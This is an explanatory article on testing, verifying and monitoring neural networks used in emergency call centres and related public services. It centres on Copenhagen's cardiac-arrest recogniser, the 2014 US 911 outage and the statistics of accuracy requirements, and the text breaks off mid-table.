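# Verifying and debugging neural networks for emergency response and other critical public services

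## What neural networks do in emergency services and why they differ from ordinary software

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numerical parameters, called weights, which are set by a training procedure that works through examples rather than by a programmer. Emergency call centres, hospitals and warning services now use neural networks to transcribe and translate calls, answer routine enquiries, flag likely emergencies, and forecast storms and floods. Engineers' usual methods for checking software help only partly in judging whether a network is fit for such work, because most of them start from a written description of what the program should do in each case, and people use neural networks when they can't write such a description.

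### What is in use in late 2026

Most neural networks in call centres either assist the dispatcher, the person who handles an emergency call and decides what help to send, or work on non-emergency calls. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed examples in March 2025. Nashville's centre had been transcribing calls live since June 2024. Orleans Parish in Louisiana was using live translation instead of an outside interpreter. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software picked out keywords and alerted a supervisor to a critical incident during the call.

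Voice agents have spread on non-emergency lines. An automated assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, was processing up to 40% of calls on the administrative lines, according to CISA. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a regional dispatch centre that plans to phase in a multilingual system for the same purpose. Centres are adopting these systems largely because of staffing. Many are short of people and handle a heavy load of non-emergency calls, according to NPR's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a police chief, describes pilots that also assess a call's urgency and route it, but he calls them limited in scope.

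Software that prompts dispatchers as they triage calls, or sort them by urgency, is also arriving. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, from the professional body APCO International, reports a June 2026 agreement to build APCO's call protocols into a product from the software firm GovWorx. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes AI in this role as a decision-support tool, meaning the dispatcher still makes the decision.

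Other networks review calls afterwards. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) describes one in a Californian city that receives about 600,000 calls a year. Under national standards, supervisors should review at least 2% of those calls, or 12,000. The new program, also from GovWorx and still in a pilot in February 2026, scores every call for things like tone and follow-up questions, and supervisors then review the ones it flags. GovWorx says about 250 other centres use the technology.

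Outside the call centre, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a neural forecasting model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and Google publishes river-flood forecasts from neural networks.

It is harder to establish how common these uses are. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are "using, piloting or evaluating AI", which could include a centre that has only begun to compare products. The sample also consists of 740 emergency communications professionals, not 740 centres, so the figure should not be read as the share of centres with a network in service. Verizon (2026) reports that nearly 32% of public safety personnel use AI daily on the job, almost three times the share of the year before. That survey covers far more than call centres, and Verizon sells communications services to public safety agencies. Neither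 percentage shows how many centres use a network's output when handling live emergencies.

### How a network computes and learns

Take a network far smaller than any in use, invented here for illustration. It has two inputs, both between 0 and 1. The first, $x_1$, is the confidence that the caller has said the patient isn't breathing. The second, $x_2$, is the confidence that the caller has mentioned the patient talking. A first layer forms two weighted sums of these inputs and replaces any negative result with zero:

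$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; -x_1 + 2x_2)$$

Engineers call this cut-off at zero a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and each piece of evidence would always count for the same amount whatever else the caller had said. A second layer combines the two results into a score, and a standard formula squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

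$$z = 1.5h_1 - 2h_2 - 1 \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the caller has clearly said that the patient isn't breathing and hasn't mentioned the patient talking, so that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Then $h_1 = 1.5$, $h_2 = 0$, the score is 1.25 and the probability is 0.78. With an alert threshold of 0.5, the network raises an alert. If the caller has also clearly said that the patient is talking, $h_1$ falls to 0.5, $h_2$ rises to 1, the score is −2.25 and the probability is just under 0.10, so the network doesn't raise an alert.

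Suppose the second call was a cardiac arrest after all, and the caller had said "he was talking a minute ago". Training uses such cases to adjust the network. It runs the network on recorded calls with known outcomes, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. A common measure of error for a true arrest is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to the score is $p - 1$, here about −0.905. If we use a step size of 0.1 and change only the numbers in the second layer to keep the arithmetic short, 1.5 becomes 1.545, −2 becomes −1.910 and the constant −1 becomes −0.910. The probability for this call rises from 0.095 to 0.114.

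That is a tiny gain, but training repeats the step many times over a large collection of calls. The same step also raised the output for the first call from 0.78 to 0.80, though nothing was wrong with it. The network uses the same weights for every call, so correcting its output for one call also changes its output for others.

Networks in practical use do the same operations with far more layers and often millions of weights. Their inputs are long arrays of numbers instead of two statements, and nobody assigns a meaning to the intermediate results.

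### One call through the Copenhagen recogniser

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient's chances depend on someone nearby starting chest compressions within minutes. A dispatcher can talk the caller through compressions, but only after recognising the cardiac arrest. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* estimates that up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised during the initial emergency call.

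In September 2018, Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which covers 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year, began a trial of a neural network to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system worked. Police answer calls to 112 and bring in a medical dispatcher, who is a nurse or paramedic. The network listens in the background without asking questions.

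*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a two-stage system for detecting cardiac arrest in emergency calls. A convolutional network, which slides the same small set of weights along a signal to find recurring patterns, turns the audio into text. A classifier then uses the text to estimate whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. The developers trained and tested the system on unedited recordings of emergency calls, with no other personal data. Because the classifier works from the transcript, any word transcribed wrongly reaches it as if the caller had said it. Hildt notes that the system, built for Danish, had limitations with dialects, accents and callers who spoke another language.

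Every second, the recogniser recomputes the probability from everything in the call so far. For example, a woman might report that her husband has collapsed. After 20 seconds the probability might be 0.15 (the values in this example are made up). It rises to 0.40 when she mentions a strange snoring noise, and to 0.80 at 50 seconds, when she says that his chest isn't moving. Once the probability exceeds a threshold the operators set in advance, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. In the trial calls where dispatchers could see the alert, it appeared on average about 83 seconds into the call.

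The alert comes without an explanation. It doesn't interrupt the dispatcher's other work, and the dispatcher may ignore it. A dispatcher who accepts it has instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. People choose the threshold, and a lower one would catch more arrests but also raise more false alarms. In the trial, the recogniser picked up more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

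### A fault that engineers could find: the 911 outage of April 2014

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, a routing hub in Englewood, Colorado, stopped delivering emergency calls to 81 call centres in seven US states. More than 11 million people lost dependable access to 911 for up to six hours. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, investigated the outage. Its report, *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), found that over 6,600 calls were lost, though it appears that nobody died.

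A counter in the software caused the failure. Intrado, the company that ran the hub, used a software module to assign each call to an outgoing line of an older type, and the module numbered each assignment in a log. Intrado had programmed a maximum for that number. At 11:54 p.m. Pacific time the count reached the maximum and the module stopped assigning lines, so requests timed out and the calls did not go through. IEEE Spectrum quotes a *Washington Post* article that put the limit at 40 million calls.

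Intrado had a second hub in Miami that could have taken over immediately. But the first alarms came an hour after the failure, and a default setting had labelled them "low level". The staff, who were also investigating an unrelated outage in Oregon, didn't notice the several thousand minor alarms that followed. At about six in the morning they found the problem and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost at once. In northern California, some of the affected centres learned of the outage only when the FCC's investigators contacted them.

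Despite the damage it did, the fault was tractable because it was in one module and had a single cause, which made the repair clear. Intrado raised the limit and began checking the counter every week. It also added an alarm for a fall in the share of completed calls, and automatic rerouting for any call that the first hub couldn't process. The FCC concluded that with these changes the outage most likely wouldn't have happened. An engineer could confirm that the higher limit worked by setting a copy of the old counter one short of its maximum, placing two calls and watching the second fail, then repeating the test from the same count on the new version and seeing both go through.

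When a neural network misses a cardiac arrest, there is no faulty line of code to repair, because no line states what a cardiac arrest sounds like. In the small network above, the missed call scored 0.10 because of how eight numbers combined, and every multiplication was correct. An engineer could change the weights until this call produced an alert, but then every other call with the same two inputs would produce one too, including those where a panicking caller is wrong about the breathing and the patient is sitting up and talking. The call may not even have contained any sign of the arrest. Hildt reports that the dispatchers and the recogniser missed the same patients, though the recogniser missed fewer of them, which suggests that some callers give very little information.

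The contrast is only partial. Intrado's limit was in ordinary, readable code, yet nobody noticed it until the night it caused a failure. Networks also depend on the ordinary software around them. During the Copenhagen trial, downtime meant that the recogniser processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls the service received, and changing the network's weights would not have recovered the rest. Some of a network's own errors can also be traced to a specific cause, such as a batch of wrongly labelled recordings, but an engineer can't assume that a given error has one.

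### Testing, verification, debugging and monitoring

Testing means running a system on cases with known answers and counting the errors to estimate how often it is right on similar cases. Blomberg and colleagues could test the recogniser because Denmark keeps a registry of cardiac arrests, which they matched against the calls. The result applies to next year's calls only to the extent that they resemble the ones in the test.

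From here on, "verification" means proof, though engineers often use the word for any kind of checking. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the network must do for a defined set of inputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network meets the specification or to find a counterexample, an input in the set that leads to an output that violates it.

A proof for the small network takes only a few lines. Suppose the specification requires the network to raise no alert when $x_2 = 1$, meaning that the caller has definitely mentioned the patient talking, for any value of $x_1$ between 0 and 1. Then $h_1$ is at most 0.5 and $h_2$ is at least 1, so the score never exceeds −2.25 and the probability stays below 0.10. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. Those inputs include the call about the man who was talking a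 minute ago, so the network misses his cardiac arrest even though it meets its specification.

Debugging starts from a known error. It involves finding out why the system went wrong and how to fix it, then checking that the fix hasn't broken cases the system used to handle correctly. The counter's error had a clear explanation, and the repair affected little else. Errors in a network may have no clear explanation, and each fix requires more checking because the network uses the same weights for every call.

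Monitoring means watching a system in operation to learn whether it is working on the cases now coming in. Intrado's new alarm, for example, compares completed calls with all calls over 15 minutes and goes off when the completed share drops, whatever the reason. Something similar is possible for the recogniser, which flagged 5,847 of the 169,049 calls it processed, about 3.5%. A sudden fall to 1% would give staff good reason to investigate. But while a lost call immediately shows up in the gap between calls received and calls completed, a missed cardiac arrest produces no alert, so the dispatcher's screen looks the same as it would for a sprained ankle. Copenhagen could count its misses only afterwards, from the registry.

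## Setting the required accuracy and testing whether it is met

The recogniser makes few enough errors if its missed arrests and false alerts stay within what the service will tolerate. Showing this requires a test with enough calls to rule out higher error rates.

### Correct and wrong calls in Copenhagen

Blomberg and colleagues reported three measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of cardiac arrests that the system flags, specificity is the share of other calls that it leaves unflagged, and positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. Of the 169,049 calls that the recogniser processed between September 2018 and December 2019, 1,110 were cardiac arrests. Applying the reported percentages to those totals gives these approximate counts:

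| | Recogniser | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 944 | 860 |
| Arrests missed | 166 | 250 |
| False alarms | 4,370 | 680 |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 163,570 | 167,260 |
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The recogniser found 84 more arrests than the dispatchers did, but more than four in five of its alerts were false. This is mostly because arrests are so rare. For each arrest, there were 151 calls about something else. With a specificity of 97.4%, the recogniser raises a false alert on 2.6% of those, or about four, while the arrest itself has an 85% chance of producing a correct one. In general, if a share $\pi$ of calls are arrests,

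$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

If one call in ten were a cardiac arrest, the same network would have a positive predictive value of 78%. It would need a specificity of about 99.4% for half of its alerts to be correct at Copenhagen's actual rate.

Overall accuracy, the share of all calls classified correctly, is a poor measure when the emergency is this rare. The recogniser's overall accuracy is 97.3%, but a program that never raised an alert would reach 99.3% while missing every arrest.

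The trial's percentages imply about 5,310 alerts, but its reported total is 5,847. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,811 alerts in 169,236 calls over the same months, with a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 97.1%. Both sets of figures lead to much the same conclusions.

The results also agree with an earlier test on recordings. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the network on 108,607 calls from 2014, always testing it on recordings it had not been trained on, and found a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 97.3%. That test used the network's classification at the end of each recording. The live system has to raise its alert while the caller is still on the line, so it wasn't obvious that it would be as accurate.

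### Turning the costs of errors into a requirement

A network has to improve on the dispatchers' present performance, because that is what callers get if the service rejects the network. The dispatchers missed 22.5% of cardiac arrests, so a network that misses 15% would miss fewer than they do.

A recogniser has to be compared with dispatchers at the centre where it will be used. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* reports that dispatchers recognise between 46% and 98% of cardiac arrests, depending on the study. A recogniser with 85% sensitivity could help a great deal at the bottom of that range but would probably add little at the top. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, found that dispatchers often miss an arrest because the patient is gasping and the caller describes this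 as breathing. How often that happens depends partly on how dispatchers question callers, which differs between centres. Even in Copenhagen the comparison is imperfect, because dispatchers saw about half of the alerts during the trial, and some of those may have helped them.

To decide how much better the network must be, the service has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. A missed arrest delays help, and each minute without help cuts the patient's chance of revival by 7–10%, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018). According to *To explain or not to explain?*, survival becomes unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2016) states that survival rarely exceeds 10% and that recognition can increase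 it threefold. Some of that increase may come from other differences between the patients, so the effect of recognition could be smaller.

A false alert can send help to someone who doesn't need it, which may delay help for another patient. It may also lead the caller to start compressions on someone whose heart is beating. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, consider the harm from such compressions low compared with the value of compressions to a patient in arrest.

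For a rough calculation, suppose 12% of patients survive when the dispatcher recognises the arrest and 4% when the dispatcher doesn't. Each miss then causes 0.08 extra deaths on average. Suppose also that one false alert in 1,000 causes a death by delaying help for someone else. One miss then does as much harm as 80 false alerts. The dispatchers' 250 misses and 680 false alerts are equivalent to 250 × 80 + 680 = 20,680 false alerts. The recogniser's 166 misses and 4,370 false alerts are equivalent to 166 × 80 + 4,370 = 17,650, so the recogniser does better under these assumptions.

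If four in every 1,000 false alerts lead to a death, the weight of a miss falls to that of 20 false alerts. The recogniser then does worse than the dispatchers, with a total of 7,690 against their 5,680. The two have equal totals when one miss weighs as much as about 44 false alerts.

The same calculation gives the required specificity. At a ratio of 80 to 1, a network with 85% sensitivity can raise up to 7,400 false alerts before it does worse than the dispatchers, so its specificity must be at least 95.6%. At 20 to 1 it can raise only 2,360, and the required specificity rises to 98.6%. The recogniser's specificity of 97.4% meets the first requirement but not the second. The people responsible for the service, rather than the engineers, should choose the ratio, because it is a judgement about patients and ambulances, and they should choose it before they see the test results.

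Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. In one of them, by Wang and colleagues, a triage model was correct for 60.8% of cases and call-centre specialists for 47.6%. The model overrated the urgency of fewer cases (31.1% against 45.7%) but underrated it in more (8.1% against 6.7%). If underrating urgency is more than about ten times as bad as overrating it, the specialists did better despite their lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues recommend setting separate acceptable thresholds for each dispatch task.

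The discussion so far treats the recogniser as a replacement for the dispatcher, but Copenhagen used it as an assistant. Blomberg and colleagues therefore calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests among the trial's calls and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest. The increase is smaller than the number of false alerts because nearly two thirds of the patients concerned had received a full cardiac-arrest response anyway. In practice, dispatchers did not act on every alert, and seeing the alerts did not significantly improve their recognition of arrests.

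### Choosing the threshold, and why calibration matters

A service can use the same costs to set the alert threshold. Suppose the probability of an arrest is $p$, a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alert costs $C_F$. Staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$ and raising an alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, so an alert is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The threshold is about 1.2% (1/81) at 80 to 1 and about 4.8% (1/21) at 20 to 1. Both are far below 50% because even a small chance of an arrest justifies a response when missing one is so much worse than responding unnecessarily.

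The formula works only if the network's probabilities are calibrated. This means that among all the calls to which the network gives a probability of 5%, about 5% are arrests, and likewise for every other value. To check this, an engineer groups test calls by predicted probability and counts the arrests in each group. If 1,000 calls have predicted probabilities close to 5% but only 10 are arrests, the network has overstated the risk fivefold. A service that sets its threshold at 4.8%, intending to accept 20 false alerts for each arrest found, would then raise alerts on calls where the chance of an arrest is about 1%, which produces nearly 100 false alerts for each arrest.

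Calibration alone doesn't make a network useful. A program that gave every call a probability of 0.66%, the overall share of cardiac arrests among calls in Copenhagen, would be calibrated but couldn't distinguish cardiac arrests from other calls. A network can also rank calls well but be badly calibrated. Engineers can often correct its probabilities without retraining it, by fitting a curve that maps each score to the observed share of cardiac arrests. They may need to repeat this when the network moves to another service. If cardiac arrests are half as common among the new centre's calls, low probabilities that were right at the old centre will be about double what they should be.

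Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 studies in their review that developed a new model had checked its calibration or tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

A service can also choose a threshold without relying on calibration. It runs the network on recorded calls, lowers the threshold step by step and counts the additional cardiac arrests found and false alerts added at each step. If a step finds 20 more arrests and adds 1,000 false alerts, there are 50 false alerts for each additional arrest. The step is worthwhile if the service accepts up to 80 false alerts per additional arrest, but not if it accepts only 20. *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (Byrsell, Claesson and Ringh, 2021) took a similar approach, examining a Swedish system at settings that allowed different rates of false alerts. Lowering the threshold can also make alerts come earlier. *Artificial Intelligence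 in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that, in a set of 851 arrest calls, machine learning recognised 36% within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers.

Engineers should then test the chosen threshold on a fresh set of calls, because accuracy measured on the same calls used to pick the best threshold will usually be too high. They also need to count alerts over whole calls. A recogniser that updates every second has 300 chances to cross the threshold in a five-minute call, so a false-alarm rate measured at a single moment would be lower than the rate for the whole call.

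### What a test of a given size can show

Suppose a service wants fewer than 1% of arrests to go unrecognised, and a network recognises every arrest in a test. How many arrests must the test contain? If the true miss rate is $p$, and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ arrests without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally claim 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$ when that chance is no more than 5%, which requires

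$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than 1% of cardiac arrests, you need to test it on 299 arrests without a single miss. For 0.1%, you need 2,995. The number is approximately $3/p$, where $p$ is the miss rate you want to rule out. The recogniser in Copenhagen processed about 69 arrests a month, so collecting the cases would take about 4 months for 1% and 43 months for 0.1%. Non-emergency calls don't count towards these totals because they contain no arrests to miss.

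The formula assumes that there are no misses at all. When there are some, as in Copenhagen, the usual approach is to give a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. Wilson's formula, which behaves reasonably well even with few cases, gives the limits as

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

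where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96. For 944 arrests recognised out of 1,110, the interval runs from 82.8% to 87.0%. Specificity rests on nearly 168,000 calls, and its interval is only about 0.15 percentage points wide.

The uncertainty is greater for smaller groups. Callers who share a particular first language might report 3% of arrests, or 33 cases. If the recogniser found 28 of them, its sensitivity would again be about 85%, but the interval would run from 69% to 93%. Sixteen months of calls would therefore be too few to rule out that the network is considerably worse for these callers than for everyone else.

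Published studies often use samples smaller than that. Lee and colleagues list a study that reports 95% accuracy on 20 test cases, for which the same formula gives an interval from 76% to 99%. Perera and colleagues examined emergency calls in Western Australia that dispatchers had treated as cardiac arrests. They found that 7 of the 11 patients described as gasping were in arrest, and gave an interval from 31% to 89% for that proportion.

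A service can plan a test large enough that the confidence interval is likely to be sufficiently narrow. If it requires a sensitivity above 80% and expects the network to achieve 85%, it needs about 620 cardiac arrests, or nine months of Copenhagen calls, for a 90% chance that the whole interval lies above 80%. With only 200 arrests, the chance is about 50%, so a network that meets the requirement might fail the test.

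Testing the network and the dispatchers on the same calls makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard call is likely to be hard for both. In the recordings from 2014, Blomberg and colleagues found 918 eligible cardiac arrests. The network recognised 117 that the dispatchers had missed, and the dispatchers recognised 10 that the network had missed. The network's recognition rate was therefore 11.7 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9.4 to 13.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

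### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Some systems must meet much stricter requirements than these. In civil aviation, the customary limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets such a limit. By the formula above, the software would have to run for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years.

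Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers remove faults, but they found that this too needs an impractical amount of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But there is no good reason to assume independence, and checking it would need about as much testing as checking the combined system directly.

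In the 2014 recordings, the assumption that the dispatchers and the network make independent errors was badly wrong. The dispatchers missed 253 of the 918 cardiac arrests and the network missed 146. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 40 of the same arrests, but they both missed 136.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a set of probabilities that expresses what the assessor believes before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose the assessor begins with no idea of a network's miss rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ arrests without a miss, the probability of getting through another $m$ without one is

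$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 299 arrests without a miss, the probability of another 299 without a miss is about one half, and the probability of another 299,000 is about one in a thousand. A clean record is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting performance over a similar number of cases, but a very poor one when the number is a thousand times larger. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that assessors have other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, but doubted that it could justify confidence in the longer prediction.

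Emergency services run into this limit even with requirements much less strict than aviation's. If an automated agent answered calls directly, the service might require fewer than one dangerous error per million calls. To show that the agent met this requirement, the service would need three million calls without a dangerous error, which is as many emergency calls as Copenhagen receives in 23 years.

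### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who has studied how developers built and checked a system usually has some idea of its miss rate, but may find it hard to justify a full prior that gives a probability to every possible miss rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed later, requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

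For example, the assessor might be 90% sure, before any testing, that a network misses no more than one arrest in 10,000. The service wants to know whether the rate is below one in 1,000. Write $\theta$ for the 90%, $\varepsilon$ for the one in 10,000 and $p$ for the one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$, the worst rate that the belief allows, and the remaining 10% just above $p$, where a network is most likely to pass the test without deserving to. After $n$ arrests without a miss, the probability that the rate is no more than $p$ is therefore at least

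$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

This reaches 95% after 830 arrests, or about a year in Copenhagen, compared with 2,995 arrests and 43 months under the ordinary formula. Most of the reduction comes from the initial 90% belief. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 3,270 arrests, more than the ordinary formula requires. Even with the 90% belief, very low rates still require a very large test. If both rates were a thousand times smaller, the test would need about 830,000 cases, compared with three million under the ordinary formula.

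For some systems the assessor can also argue that there may be no faults at all. The assessor might assign a simple program with a thorough proof, say, a 90% probability of being perfect. The chance that it never fails is then at least 90% however long it runs, so Littlewood and Strigini's even odds no longer apply. This argument doesn't work for the cardiac-arrest recogniser, which regularly misses arrests, and it is hard to see how it could work for any network that interprets what distressed people say on the telephone.

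The method also requires the initial belief to rest on evidence other than the test itself, or the assessor counts the same evidence twice. The cases must be independent, and the miss rate must stay the same from the test into operation, which means no retraining and no change in the calls. If the test produces a single miss, the guaranteed probability falls to zero, because the least favourable prior can put the 90% on a miss rate of exactly zero, which the miss has ruled out. To get a useful answer, the assessor must then add and defend another belief, such as a lowest plausible miss rate.

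### Representative cases and a sound reference diagnosis

Every calculation so far treats the test cases as independent draws from the calls that the network will handle. If the calls in use differ from those in the test, which engineers call distribution shift, even a narrow confidence interval describes the network's accuracy only on calls like those in the test.

Exclusions can cause this even within one service. The registry contained 1,147 cardiac arrests for the 2014 calls, but Blomberg and colleagues left out 126 that ambulance crews had witnessed and 103 in which someone had started resuscitation before calling. These exclusions are sensible, since the arrest either hadn't happened yet or was already obvious, but the 84.1% therefore applies only to the remaining 918.

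Downtime caused by undersized servers had a larger effect in the trial. The 85.0% excludes the quarter of calls that the recogniser never processed. Arrests were as likely as other calls to fall in these gaps, so across all the calls Copenhagen received, the system flagged only about 64% of eligible arrests, fewer than the dispatchers recognised. A service deciding whether to rely on the system needs both the 64% and the 85.0%.

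Test cases are not independent when they share a cause. Three neighbours who ring about the same collapsed man tend to describe him in similar words, so a network that recognises the cardiac arrest in one call will probably recognise it in the others. If 299 calls without a miss came from 150 patients, and calls about the same patient always had the same result, the test would rule out a miss rate of 2% but not one of 1%. For this reason, the trial excluded repeated calls about the same incident.

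The reference diagnosis, the answer a test counts as true, needs the same care. In Copenhagen, the reference was the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, which includes patients whom bystanders or ambulance staff tried to resuscitate. It records an arrest whether or not the network or the dispatcher recognised it. A service that checked only the calls its network had flagged could count false alerts but would never find a missed arrest.

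Even in a good registry, the rules for which cases count affect the results. According to Blomberg and colleagues, 13% of the false alerts in the later analysis, roughly 600 calls, concerned patients who showed irreversible signs of death. These patients' hearts had stopped, but nobody could have revived them, so counting the alerts as wrong makes sense if the aim is to save lives. Counting them as correct would raise the positive predictive value from about 17% to 28% with no change in the network.

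Dispatchers' false alarms are even harder to define, because a dispatcher may suspect an arrest without recording it in a standard form. For the 2014 calls, the researchers searched the dispatch logs for words such as "lifeless" and "CPR". By that count, the dispatchers' positive predictive value was 33.0%, compared with 55.8% in the trial. The dispatchers may have improved, but a difference in how the studies counted false alarms could also explain part of the gap. In Western Australia, Perera and colleagues found that 85.3% of the calls dispatched as cardiac arrests were in fact arrests, but they excluded several kinds of call, such as those where the caller wasn't with the patient. None of these figures is a suitable target for a network in another city.

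Studies of severe injury, like those of cardiac arrest, measure accuracy against different references, so their results can't be ranked against each other. *Machine Learning–Based Text Analysis to Predict Severely Injured Patients* used the ambulance crew's judgement at the scene. A Scottish study used a score that only a hospital can assign, and the two groups of staff it compared had sensitivities of 11% and 26%. Many studies also report too little to allow a comparison. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* found that only two of the 18 studies it reviewed gave all the measures of accuracy.

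Errors in the reference diagnosis matter more as the accuracy requirement gets stricter. Suppose a network recognises 999 in every 1,000 cardiac arrests, and a service tests it on 2,995 calls that its registry lists as arrests. If the registry is wrong about just 0.5% of them, around 15 of those patients weren't in arrest. If the network correctly doesn't flag those calls, the test will still count them as misses, alongside about three real ones, and the service will estimate a miss rate about six times the true one.

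## Finding errors that the average score hides

A network can have an acceptable average score and still fail badly on some kinds of call. Suppose, as an invented example, that a recogniser finds 88% of cardiac arrests when the caller speaks the local language fluently and 58% when the caller doesn't. If less fluent callers report one arrest in ten, the overall sensitivity is 85%, the same as in Copenhagen. At a centre where they report four in ten, the same network would find only 76%. A service therefore needs to know which kinds of call the network gets wrong, as well as how many errors it makes overall.

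### How calls can change

Distribution shift takes several forms, which need different remedies. In covariate shift, only the inputs change. For example, a call centre might replace its telephone system with one that compresses voices more heavily. Callers would describe cardiac arrests in the same words as before, but the network would transcribe more of those words wrongly. Engineers can often detect covariate shift without knowing any outcomes, by comparing the new recordings with the old ones.

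The proportion of calls that involve the emergency can also change. During a flu epidemic, the number of calls might double while the number of cardiac arrests stays the same. If Copenhagen's recogniser kept its sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would fall from 17.8% to 9.7%. The network would still distinguish arrests from other calls as well as before, so the remedy is to adjust its probabilities and perhaps its threshold.

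Concept shift, a change in the relation between signs and outcome, is harder to deal with. For example, a public campaign might teach people to tell the dispatcher if someone "isn't breathing normally". Before the campaign, few callers used the phrase, and most of those who did were describing a cardiac arrest. Afterwards, people also use it for asthma and panic attacks, but the network still treats it as strong evidence of an arrest and needs retraining on newer calls. Each recording sounds ordinary, so the service may not notice the problem until it matches calls with outcomes.

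### Testing at a new site

Moving a network to another site can bring all of these changes at once. In an external validation, researchers run a finished system on cases from a site that supplied none of its training data and compare its outputs with what happened to the patients.

Hospitals learned the value of looking for hidden errors from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. From 2021 onwards, outside validations found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, and that its probabilities were badly calibrated. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one reason was its use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics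 because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on them may flag patients whom staff are already treating.

These studies usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version produced values from 0.47 to 0.83.

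In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. Neither version is a neural network, but both are trained on past cases, so they face the same difficulty at a new site. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

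| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
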